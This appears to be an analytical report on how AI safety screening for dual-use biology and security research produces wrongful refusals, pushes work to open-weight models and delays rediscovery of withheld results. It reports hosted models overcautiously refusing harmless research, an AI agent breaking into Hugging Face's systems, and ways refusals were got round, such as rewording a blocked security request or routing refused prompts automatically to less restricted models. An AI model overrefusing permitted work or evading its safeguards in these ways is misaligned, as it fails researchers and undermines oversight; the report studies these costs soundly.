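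BioFirewall also refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them described the same experiment, switching off a single gene, with only the gene's name changed. The result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 1.03 percent if the 288 plans are treated as independent, or up to 63.2 percent if only the three templates are counted. It also leaves out delays. In a worked example, BioFirewall sent a plan to switch off TP53, a much-studied cancer gene, to human review.

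*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much a safety filter's measured error rate can depend on the harmless prompts used to test it. It tested the same filters on ordinary harmless prompts and on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. For one filter, the gap between the share of harmful prompts blocked and the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 87 percentage points to 22. The harmful prompts were the same in both tests, so the share of harmless prompts blocked must have risen by 65 points. For another filter, it rose by only 9. Dual-use research resembles the suspicious-looking prompts more than it resembles everyday chat, so a filter's low error rate on general traffic is a poor predictor of how often it will block a virologist's harmless requests.

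### Many checks on one project

Error rates per request also understate the effect on automated research, because one project can involve hundreds of requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, a project with 500 requests has a 22 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. At the older rate of 0.38 percent, the chance is 85 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice errors cluster by subject, so a mathematics project may have none and a virology project dozens. The Fable 5 tester warned that when several agents work together, one blocked request can halt the whole session.

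Wrongful refusals from separate layers of screening add up in the same way. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots with seven layers of protection, estimates that 7.8 percent of legitimate questions would be blocked if each layer could refuse independently. Four independent checks on a research project, from idea to final draft, would block the same share of legitimate projects if each wrongly refused 2 percent. *CivicShield* lowers its estimate to below 3 percent by having most single flags raise a risk score instead of causing a refusal. Both of its estimates come from a model of the system, not from real use.

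### How much research looks dangerous

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) examines papers rather than requests, using bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. The team collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 and searched their titles and abstracts for terms from American and international lists of dangerous agents and techniques. This left 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 signs of dual-use content, such as changes to the range of animals a virus can infect. The team flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any sign.

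The team flagged 232 of the 1,000. If the older papers are similar, about 1 percent of all the papers, or around 100 in every 10,000, would pass the keyword search and then be flagged. That would be ten times the number of dangerous results in the example above.

A flag in this study does not mean that a paper is dangerous. One flagged paper examined how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, which is ordinary public-health research. The team did not have experts check the flags on a large scale, and says its scores don't measure whether anyone could use a paper to cause harm. Reading only titles and abstracts could also miss dangerous details in the methods. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how much biology an automated screen might stop, without showing which of that work should be stopped.

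### The rising cost of a tighter threshold

A classifier typically gives each result a score and flags those above a threshold the developer chooses. The highest-scoring results are the easiest to recognise as dangerous. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous results, but it also flags more harmless ones, which are more common at lower scores.

Ali and colleagues measured this trade-off with a protein classifier that they tested separately from the released BioFirewall system. They used 482 toxins, as stand-ins for more dangerous proteins, and 362 harmless proteins. At one threshold, the classifier caught 72 percent of the toxins and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the harmless proteins. At a stricter threshold, it caught 98.8 percent and wrongly flagged 8 percent. The stricter threshold caught about 129 more toxins and wrongly flagged 25 more harmless proteins, which seems worthwhile.

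But more than half of the test proteins were toxins. If only 10 of 10,000 results were dangerous, then at the same rates the first threshold would catch 7.2 of them on average and flag about 110 harmless results, or 15 for each dangerous one caught. The tighter threshold would catch another 2.7 and flag about 690 more harmless results, or roughly 257 for each additional dangerous one caught.

The general formula is:

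extra harmless flags per extra dangerous result caught = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (Δ*f* / Δ*s*)

Here *p* is the share of results that are dangerous, Δ*f* is the increase in the false-positive rate, and Δ*s* is the increase in the share of dangerous results caught. If one result in 1,000 is dangerous, the first factor is 999. The second factor rises as the threshold moves into more ambiguous material. The exact numbers are uncertain because only four false positives determine the first threshold, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its 72 percent catch rate runs from 43 to 89 percent.

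Flagging 257 harmless results may still be worthwhile if catching one more dangerous result prevents a catastrophe. But if the harmless projects move elsewhere, the developer must also count the indirect risk they create there.

Better classifiers can reduce the amount of harmless work that screening stops, but the content of a request may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. The same steps could look like work on a poison. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. The company concluded that it would need information about users' accounts and institutions, because sophisticated actors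 can hide their intent.

### Decisions that researchers cannot predict or appeal

Researchers can plan around a strict rule if they know what it forbids, but planning is much harder when the same work passes one day and fails the next. Sharma and colleagues checked how consistently GPT-4.1 scored the same paper over three runs, using a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement ranged from 0.33 for details of how to make or obtain a dangerous agent to just under 0.80 for enhanced harm potential. None of the 17 signs reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions.

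Changing the model made a larger difference. On the papers that passed the keyword search, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19. An author's chance of being flagged could therefore depend heavily on which model the screener uses.

Developers can also change hosted safeguards without notice, since they can retune a classifier without releasing a new model. Whether a model answers may depend on the user too. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This may stop some dangerous users, but if OpenAI flags a researcher by mistake, Astra could refuse a question it would answer for a colleague.

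BioFirewall avoids some of this uncertainty by using fixed rules. The same structured plan always gets the same verdict, along with the rule and evidence behind it. Ali and colleagues, who built BioFirewall, argue that publishing a limit on wrongful refusals could prevent the "chilling effect" of unpredictable ones, though they did not test how researchers respond. A verified user can have a flagged plan reviewed, but no credentials can overturn a refusal.

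Anthropic's trusted-access programmes give vetted professionals Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations had access, and the company was still working with the American government to extend access to partners abroad. A biologist in another country whose harmless work Fable 5.1 blocked could not yet use Mythos 5.1 instead.

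## Switching to open-weight models when a hosted model refuses

When a hosted model refuses a request, the researcher can often send it to an open-weight model the same day, which is probably the easiest way around a strict screen. Running a large open-weight model on one's own machines takes expensive hardware, but cloud companies serve such models too, and services like OpenRouter give developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Developers using AI Gateway, a similar service from the web-hosting company Vercel, can change models by editing one line of code, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

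The evidence on switching to open-weight models comes from refused requests and from one withdrawn model, Claude Fable 5, which was offline for almost three weeks in June 2026. None of it concerns withheld papers. Nearly all of it concerns harmless work, so it is more relevant to indirect risk than to direct risk.

### The blocked analysis at Hugging Face

The clearest case occurred at Hugging Face in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending a model large numbers of genuine attack commands. The team first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran the analysis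 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days.

The disclosure does not name the hosted models, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. It quotes Hugging Face engineers saying that the safeguards treated studying an attack tool "the same as launching one".

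Hugging Face says that using its own machines also kept attack data and credentials inside the company. But it had tried hosted models first, so privacy alone had not been enough to make it start with GLM-5.2. The disclosure does not mention price. The case is therefore unusually good evidence that the work moved because of a refusal rather than for some other reason.

On July 21, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already begun its analysis with open models when the two companies' teams made contact. The access came too late to keep that analysis on a hosted model, though it could let Hugging Face use one for its next analysis. It covers only OpenAI's models, while the refusals TechTarget describes came from Anthropic's.

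One case isn't enough to estimate how often work moves after a refusal, and this one became public partly because the work did move. A company that gave up after a refusal would have had less reason to write about it. Hugging Face's business also includes hosting open-weight models, so it had people and machines ready. *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, says that most organisations could not have switched so quickly and that even Hugging Face lost time. Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay.

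In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concludes from the episode that defenders in the middle of an incident can't work with tools that refuse to examine malicious files or flag their accounts. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he has opposed policies to restrict them. The company is more careful in its disclosure. It advises defenders to prepare for incidents by vetting a capable model they can run themselves, but adds that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

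The agent behind the break-in came from OpenAI itself, not from a user whom a developer had refused, so the case is not evidence that dangerous work moves to open-weight models.

### Security firms that plan for refusals

Other security companies have had similar trouble. Paul Giorgi of ExtraHop, which sells intrusion-detection software, told TechTarget about a lab exercise in which his team asked AI agents to look for attacks on a Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs that someone was exploiting it. The team then set out the same investigation step by step and described it as a case of odd network behaviour, in which a server was making connections it had no reason to make. Most models completed that version, but one major model refused however the team worded the request.

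On most models, ExtraHop got past the refusal by reworking the request, which can take even less effort than switching models. The same model did the work a few minutes later, so a developer that saw only the first refusal might have wrongly concluded that the work had stopped or gone to a competitor.

Some firms are now building the switch into their software. In July, 15 security vendors founded the Agentic SOC Alliance, which has proposed a design that lets security teams replace the AI model in their systems. Cisco Talos describes a more specific arrangement, in which the firm keeps a hosted model for most tasks and a program automatically passes refused prompts to a less restricted model that the firm controls.

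With a program like that, nearly every refused prompt goes to an open-weight model, and nobody has to decide each time whether the task is worth the trouble of switching. The firm's displacement rate could be close to 100 percent even though it remains a loyal customer of the hosted model. An automated research system could do the same, since code like the AI Scientist's already runs with several models.

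Total usage figures are also a weak measure of how much refused work moves to other developers, because market shares can stay stable at almost any displacement rate. Suppose a developer handles 20 percent of all traffic and refuses 0.05 percent of its requests. If every refused request went to another developer, the first developer's share would fall by 0.01 percentage points. Even if it refused 5 percent of requests, its share would fall by only 1 point.

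Switching can be difficult, however, and the difficulties differ a lot between arrangements. Cisco Talos warns that a firm that wants to run a large model itself may wait months for chips, pay a great deal upfront and need specialists whom most security teams don't employ. Renting dedicated machines from a cloud company avoids most of these problems, but such machines are often scarce, and shared ones may come with the provider's own filters. A firm with a fallback model has to maintain two systems and make sure that both interpret prompts the same way. A single scientist with a harmless question has none of these problems, because almost any service that offers an open-weight model will do.

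The firms in these accounts have a commercial interest, because they sell security products and a product that keeps working when one model refuses is easier to sell. They may also add an open-weight model just to catch more flaws, regardless of refusals. Palo Alto Networks found in its own tests that no single model detected more than 40 percent of vulnerabilities and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

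Cisco Talos also asserts that state-sponsored attackers whom developers had banned from hosted models "simply moved their research" to models they run themselves. This claim matters more for direct risk because it concerns dangerous work. It is plausible, but the essay names no group, gives no numbers and doesn't say how well the attackers' work went afterwards.

### One question about molecular biology

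Biologists complain of similar refusals. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick report that Claude Opus once refused a test prompt asking for the definition of a *k*-mer (a short stretch of DNA of fixed length), but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses the same week. In September 2026 they compared how several models handled one research question.

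The question was about a method for finding microbes in a patient's sample. Most of the DNA in such a sample is human, so laboratories add saponin, a soap-like substance, to burst the human cells, and then an enzyme to destroy the DNA they release. Quick asked the models to search the literature and explain how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions. He and Constantinides chose the question partly because researchers have published little on the mechanism. Quick, an expert in the technique, graded the models' reports.

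| Model | Type | Score at "high" effort | Score at "max" effort | Cost per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted | Refused | Not run | $0.02 for the refusal |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hosted | 75% | Not run | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 75% | 85% | $0.61 and $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 60% | 85% | $0.04 and $0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 70% | 75% | $0.30 and $0.36 |
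| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open-weight | 70% | Not available | $0.07 |

The two best reports came from open-weight models, but only at an effort setting that Constantinides and Quick did not try with Claude Opus 5. At the "high" setting, Opus 5 tied with Kimi K3 for first place. Each developer defines its own settings, so "high" may mean different amounts of work for different models. DeepSeek's scores at two settings differed by 25 points, but with only one run at each, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from effort and how much from luck.

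One prompt scored by one grader is very little evidence for ranking models. Quick, the grader, also wrote the prompt, and the write-up does not mention hiding the models' names from him. The task was to summarise literature, so good scores do not show that open-weight models would do equally well at designing experiments or running a long project. One refusal also does not show how often Opus 5.5 refuses biologists. Constantinides and Quick call it a "single example".

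One example is enough to show that a harmless question refused by one hosted model can get a good answer elsewhere for five cents. But the researchers could also have stayed with Anthropic, because its slightly older Opus 5 answered the question too. A developer can keep some refused work by leaving an earlier model available. Whether users choose that model depends partly on price, and in this test the Opus 5 report cost more than 40 times as much as DeepSeek's better one. Constantinides and Quick conclude that researchers in fields Anthropic treats as risky will need a backup model for the tasks Claude refuses, though they don't advise biologists to abandon Claude.

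### When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way to get past the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. On June 30, the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026), and access resumed the next day.

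The outage differed from a refusal because the order took Fable 5 away from mathematicians as well as virologists, and because it came from a government that considered the screening too weak rather than from a developer that had tightened it. The disruption was also limited, since Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers had had only a few days to build on Fable 5.

Many people nevertheless expected customers to leave. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warned the order could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said it set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes analysts who expected companies and governments abroad to look at alternatives,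 including Chinese open-weight models.

*Quantitative Analysis*, an article written soon after the ban ended, used OpenRouter's daily counts of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, to estimate how usage had changed. It concluded that Anthropic had lost share, most of it to GLM. The first two columns of figures below are the article's, and the other two are rough estimates from its weekly totals and daily figures.

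| Week in June | Anthropic's share | GLM's share as reported | GLM's share with GLM-5.1 included | Anthropic's traffic, trillions of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | about 1.8% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | about 1.3% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% | 5.6 |

The article reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points, measured from the second week, which included the rush to try Fable 5. Measured from the first week, before Fable 5 existed, the share fell by 1.5 points. Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher in the last week than in the first, but its share fell because OpenRouter's total traffic grew faster.

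GLM's rise from zero is partly an error. The article's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so GLM's share cannot have been zero. The reported weekly figures fit GLM-5.2 alone. With both versions counted, GLM gained about 5 points between the first week and the last, and its share was already slipping by the end of the month. (The estimate for the third week assumes that June 21, which the article leaves out, was like June 20.)

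The reported shares may also not be comparable from week to week. In the first week, the seven vendors other than GLM add up to 99.8 percent, which leaves only 0.2 percent for GLM-5.1's traffic. In the last week, all eight add up to only 95.2 percent. If the article counted other vendors' traffic in the later weeks but not in the earlier ones, every listed vendor's share would seem to fall. Anthropic's share of the eight vendors' combined traffic fell only from 19.1 to 18.5 percent.

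The timing also suggests that the launch of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the loss of Fable 5. The article places the launch one day after the ban, but the order took effect on June 12 and GLM-5.2 arrived on June 16. GLM's traffic was below its usual level on the three full days in between, even on Monday, June 15, when weekend habits can't explain it, and rose fivefold on the day of the launch. The ban may still have driven the switch if users were waiting for a model good enough to replace Fable 5, and the traffic figures can't rule that out.

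Market shares also can't show which models users switched from or to. DeepSeek lost 6.8 percentage points between the first and last weeks, more than four times Anthropic's loss, and Google and Tencent lost about 3 each. Users who compare Chinese open-weight models with one another had an obvious reason to try a new one, even without an American export order.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Gordon reports that the four models they used most in the week of the ban all came from Chinese companies. In the first week of June, four Chinese vendors already accounted for two thirds of the traffic the article covers, and OpenAI accounted for 3.4 percent.

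### Other measures of the same weeks

Vercel's figures come from business applications, where OpenAI has a larger share. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11 percent of tokens in April and 29 percent in June, and its next report puts the July figure at 36 percent. The growth therefore started before the suspension and continued after Fable 5 returned.

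Anthropic's share of Vercel customers' spending on models fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, then returned to 65 percent in July. The drop looks like an effect of the suspension, although the June figure was also close to April's. But open-weight models stayed below 4 percent of spending through June, while OpenAI's share rose from 13.3 to 16.1 percent. If the suspension drove spending away from Anthropic, most of it probably went to OpenAI, another American developer of hosted models.

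Open-weight models made their large gain in July, when their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6 percent. By then Fable 5 was back, and Google accounted for most of the corresponding loss. Vercel attributes the gain to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the first open-weight models to win much of the more expensive work. It calls the demand for Kimi K3 "new rather than diverted" because use of older Kimi models hardly fell, but that does not show whether the new users came from Anthropic.

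When Fable 5 returned to Vercel's service, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Most of the earlier teams may have left, but the figures would also fit if all of them had stayed. With 100 teams in June, nine in ten July users would be new whether 90 left and 90 others joined, or all 100 stayed and 900 others joined. In the second case, the average team must have used Fable 5 far less than before, because total volume did not grow. A team that gave up on Fable 5 may have moved to Opus 4.8, which was Vercel's top model by spending in July.

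Company accounts and card payments support Vercel's finding that Anthropic recovered quickly. Hammond's Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026) reported that the order was the main reason the company's revenue growth slowed in June, and that growth had since rebounded. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses the payments company's spending records, found that 43.5 percent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June.

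*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, by Slash, another payments company, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together received 97.5 percent of Slash customers' spending on AI platforms in June and 97.8 percent in July. Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July, which again suggests that customers mostly moved between the two.

Ramp also tracks what share of businesses with any AI spending pay for platforms that serve many models, including open-weight ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts this share at 4.5 percent in January and 5.8 percent in June. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives Ramp's July figure as 6.1 percent. The 0.3-point rise from June to July was about the same as the average monthly rise since January, so there is no sign of a rush to these platforms after the suspension.

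None of these sources would have recorded the switch at Hugging Face. A company that downloads a model and runs it on machines it already owns sends no traffic through OpenRouter or Vercel and gets no bill for Ramp or Slash to count. The payment data also cover mainly American businesses, while the order targeted foreigners, who had the most reason to fear another order. The usage data therefore make a large and lasting shift among American business customers unlikely, but they do not rule out switching abroad or on private machines.

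### Refusals, price, privacy and control

Many users would choose an open-weight model even if hosted models never refused anything, and price is the most obvious reason. Gordon lists the price of a million output tokens as $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5, more than 14 times as much. The saving can be smaller in practice because some models use more tokens for the same task. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens per task, roughly as many as Opus 4.8 but 2.6 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

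The kind of work that moved is also consistent with price as a cause. On Vercel's service, most of the token share that Google lost in July went to DeepSeek. The shift was concentrated in consumer work such as personal assistants, which safeguards against weapons and hacking are unlikely to block. In coding, where mistakes are expensive, Anthropic still collected more than 80 percent of spending. If refusals were the main cause, the largest shifts would probably be in security and biology.

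Many customers who want to save money choose a cheaper closed model over an open-weight one. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that businesses are moving from the most powerful models to cheaper ones from the same American developers, and that open-weight and Chinese models are not driving the trend. Hammond reports that spending on Anthropic's Opus 5 overtook spending on the company's more expensive Fable 5 soon after its launch. Developers can also compete for these customers by cutting prices, without changing their safeguards. OpenAI cut the price of one small model by 80 percent, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

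Saving money is only part of the explanation. Ramp found that the median business using a platform that offers many models spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business with any AI spending. These heavy users add models to the ones they already have, and they are the most likely to have a replacement ready when a hosted model refuses.

Privacy is a separate motive. According to Fortune, one attraction of open-weight models is that companies can be more confident their data will not help train a competing product. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that government rules on retaining data had held back the use of Fable 5. A hospital or a defence contractor might refuse to send its data to any outside company, so looser screening would not bring it back to a hosted model.

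The wish for control is harder to separate from refusals as a reason for switching. A company may want the freedom to retrain a model for a special task, which has nothing to do with screening. But it may also want a model that nobody can withdraw, change without notice or instruct to refuse. Zhipu appealed to this wish when it launched GLM-5.2, with a message that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable". Cisco Talos wants security teams to decide for themselves what their models may do, because a developer's policy change could otherwise break their work overnight. A firm that switches for this reason may never have had a request refused, and may only worry that one will be. Strict screening would then push some work away before refusing any of it, and a displacement rate based on refused requests would not count that work.

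The motives can also combine. A biologist might try DeepSeek because Claude refused one question, and keep using it because it costs less. The refusal would then have moved much more work than it stopped. But some people whose requests are refused would have switched anyway. Suppose 30 percent of refused biology projects move to an open-weight model within three months, and so do 20 percent of similar projects that were not refused. Out of 100 refused projects, 30 would move, but only about 10 of them because of the refusal. The other 20 would have moved anyway, because of price or some other attraction.

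Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5 offers a way to measure this difference. The update allowed far more biology requests, while mathematicians had met few refusals before it. If refusals had been driving biologists to open-weight models, their use of those models should have fallen after the update compared with mathematicians' use, since both groups faced the same prices and new releases. Vercel's reports divide traffic by use, such as coding or education, but not by scientific field, so a company with access to the underlying records would have to make the comparison.

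## Withheld results that others find independently

Withholding a dangerous result can fail even if screening pushes no work elsewhere. Another team whose research isn't screened may find the same result independently, in work it would have done anyway. Withholding then only delays the result, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

Most of the evidence on rediscovered results comes from software flaws, because software projects keep dated records of who reported which flaw. None of the evidence concerns refused requests or papers that a screen for automated research held back.

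### Calculating the delay

The simplest model assumes that the chance of rediscovery is the same every month, however long the result has been secret. The chance that somebody else finds it within *t* years is then:

chance of rediscovery = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the rediscovery rate per year. If others find a share *p* of withheld results within one year, λ = −ln(1 − *p*). The half-life, the time it takes others to find half of the results, is ln 2 / λ. For example, if others find 10 percent in a year, λ is about 0.105 and the half-life is about 6.6 years.

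The rate of independent discovery depends on how many teams are searching and how likely each is to succeed. Ten independent teams with a rate of 0.01 each have a combined rate of 0.1. AI could raise the combined rate by bringing in more teams or making each team's search more thorough.

### Rates from before AI did the searching

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used records of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. A private group had developed them between 2002 and 2016 and kept most of the underlying flaws secret, which put it in a similar position to a developer withholding a paper. In a median year, outsiders disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws still in the group's stock.

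In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports among 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these flaws, 12.7 percent had been reported independently by at least two parties. The share ranged from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android.

The table converts some of these figures into half-lives, treating the shares from Herr and colleagues as yearly rates.

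| Measurement | Found again in a year | Half-life | Found again within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablon and Bogart, secret exploits | 5.76% | 11.7 years | 26% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 6.1 years | 44% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four projects | 12.7% | 5.1 years | 49% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 2.8 years | 71% |

Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two studies to differences in their questions and methods. They counted any case in which two parties reported the same flaw, while the RAND study compared the flaws one private group had found with those that became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. About 60 percent of the flaws in the RAND study were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's, whereas Herr and colleagues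 studied open-source projects.

The RAND study's own figures vary almost as much. It puts the average life of a secret exploit at 6.9 years. Under the constant-rate model, that means outsiders find 13.5 percent a year, compared with the study's yearly figure of 5.76 percent. The average comes from only 127 exploits and leaves out flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while the yearly figure apparently keeps them in the total. The choice of flaws to count can therefore change the half-life from 11.7 years to 4.8.

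Both studies probably miss many rediscoveries. The blogger hboeck objects that Ablon and Bogart could not know which flaws other groups had also found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a fix became public, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Records can be incomplete even before a fix. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

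The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In the Chrome data, a second party reported 6.9 percent of flaws within a month. At that pace the figure would have reached 58 percent after a year, but it was only 10.2 percent. Published fixes explain part of the slowdown, but researchers also tend to find easy flaws first.

Forecasts based on early rediscoveries can underestimate how long the remaining results will take to find. Suppose half of all withheld results are easy, with λ = 2 per year, and half are hard, with λ = 0.05. Others will find about 46 percent of them in the first year. Someone who assumes the same rate for every result would then expect others to find three quarters within 2.3 years, but it would take almost 14. Withholding would delay others' access to the hard results much longer than to the easy ones.

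### Simultaneous discovery in science

Scientists often reach the same result independently because they start from the same knowledge and work on the same questions. Charles Darwin had written out his theory of natural selection by 1844 but had not published it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both invented calculus. Famous pairs like these show that rediscovery happens but not how often, because nobody has a list of discoveries that only one person was likely to make to compare them with.

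Two groups using AI submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one paper, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, wrote the other. Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read later.

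Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA for proposing and criticising solutions. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier. He said the whole project took about two weeks this time.

The timing was partly a coincidence, since Ragavan and Sahai had heard a speaker pose the question at the same institute that month. The problem may also have been close to being solved. Earlier in the year, the cryptographer Anne Broadbent and her collaborators had published essentially the construction that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai, though without proving that it was as secure as researchers wanted. An outsider is much less likely to rediscover a withheld result if nobody else is asking the question.

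The proofs are also weak evidence that rediscovery defeats screening, because both groups used the same hosted model. If OpenAI had screened for this result, it could have stopped both papers. Rediscovery is a problem for a strict developer when someone can reach the result with a model the developer does not control.

### Finding Mythos's flaws with weaker models

The best-known test of that possibility involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations to find and fix software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of Mythos's analysis when his company, AISLE, tested them on the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Schneier on Security later made the stronger claim that AISLE had reproduced Mythos's findings with a smaller model and a better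 harness.

The test was much easier than the original discovery, which meant finding the flawed lines in a whole operating system. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models received short pieces of code with hints. Most found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one found the flaw in OpenBSD.

AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws, then ran a harder test. In Fort's *System Over Model*, a simple program gave cheap models the full core code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD rather than hand-picked excerpts, and the models found real flaws. That makes independent discovery with cheap models plausible, though such a program may still miss the particular flaw a developer is withholding.

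Two later studies measured how often models rediscover a particular flaw. Both told the models which files to examine but not what the flaw was.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, a Claude model once and the open-weight Kimi K2 never. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, which involves a visible copy operation with no length limit. When the models failed, they had usually settled on another plausible problem in the same file.

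In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had much more success with 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found. They ran ten cheaper models, five of them open-weight, over the code four times each. The best model found 65 of the flaws, and the best open-weight one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62.

The kind of software explains some of the difference. David and Gervais used only low-level systems code, and in *HoF-Bench* the typical model found 31 percent of the flaws in C, the language of most such code, compared with 81 percent in JavaScript. A model in *HoF-Bench* could also report up to five problems per pass, while David and Gervais asked for one. They tested a July 2025 version of Kimi K2, and the identifier of the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 is dated May 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

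*HoF-Bench* may overstate rediscovery, too. AISLE chose flaws that an AI system had already found, and because they were public, some may have been in the models' training data. But AI-found results are what a screen for automated research would withhold, and repeated attempts are cheap. Simecek and colleagues found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66 by dividing 12 passes among three models. Even so, all ten models missed the same 10 flaws in every one of the study's 80 passes, so some AI-found results remain hard for weaker models even when they are told where to look.

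### Duplicate reports in 2026

Software maintainers have seen rediscovery become common. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the security team for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said that two people reporting the same flaw "never happened before" but now happened daily.

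Duplicate reports also arrive quickly. The Linux kernel maintainer greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found flaw on the same day. Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that such flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

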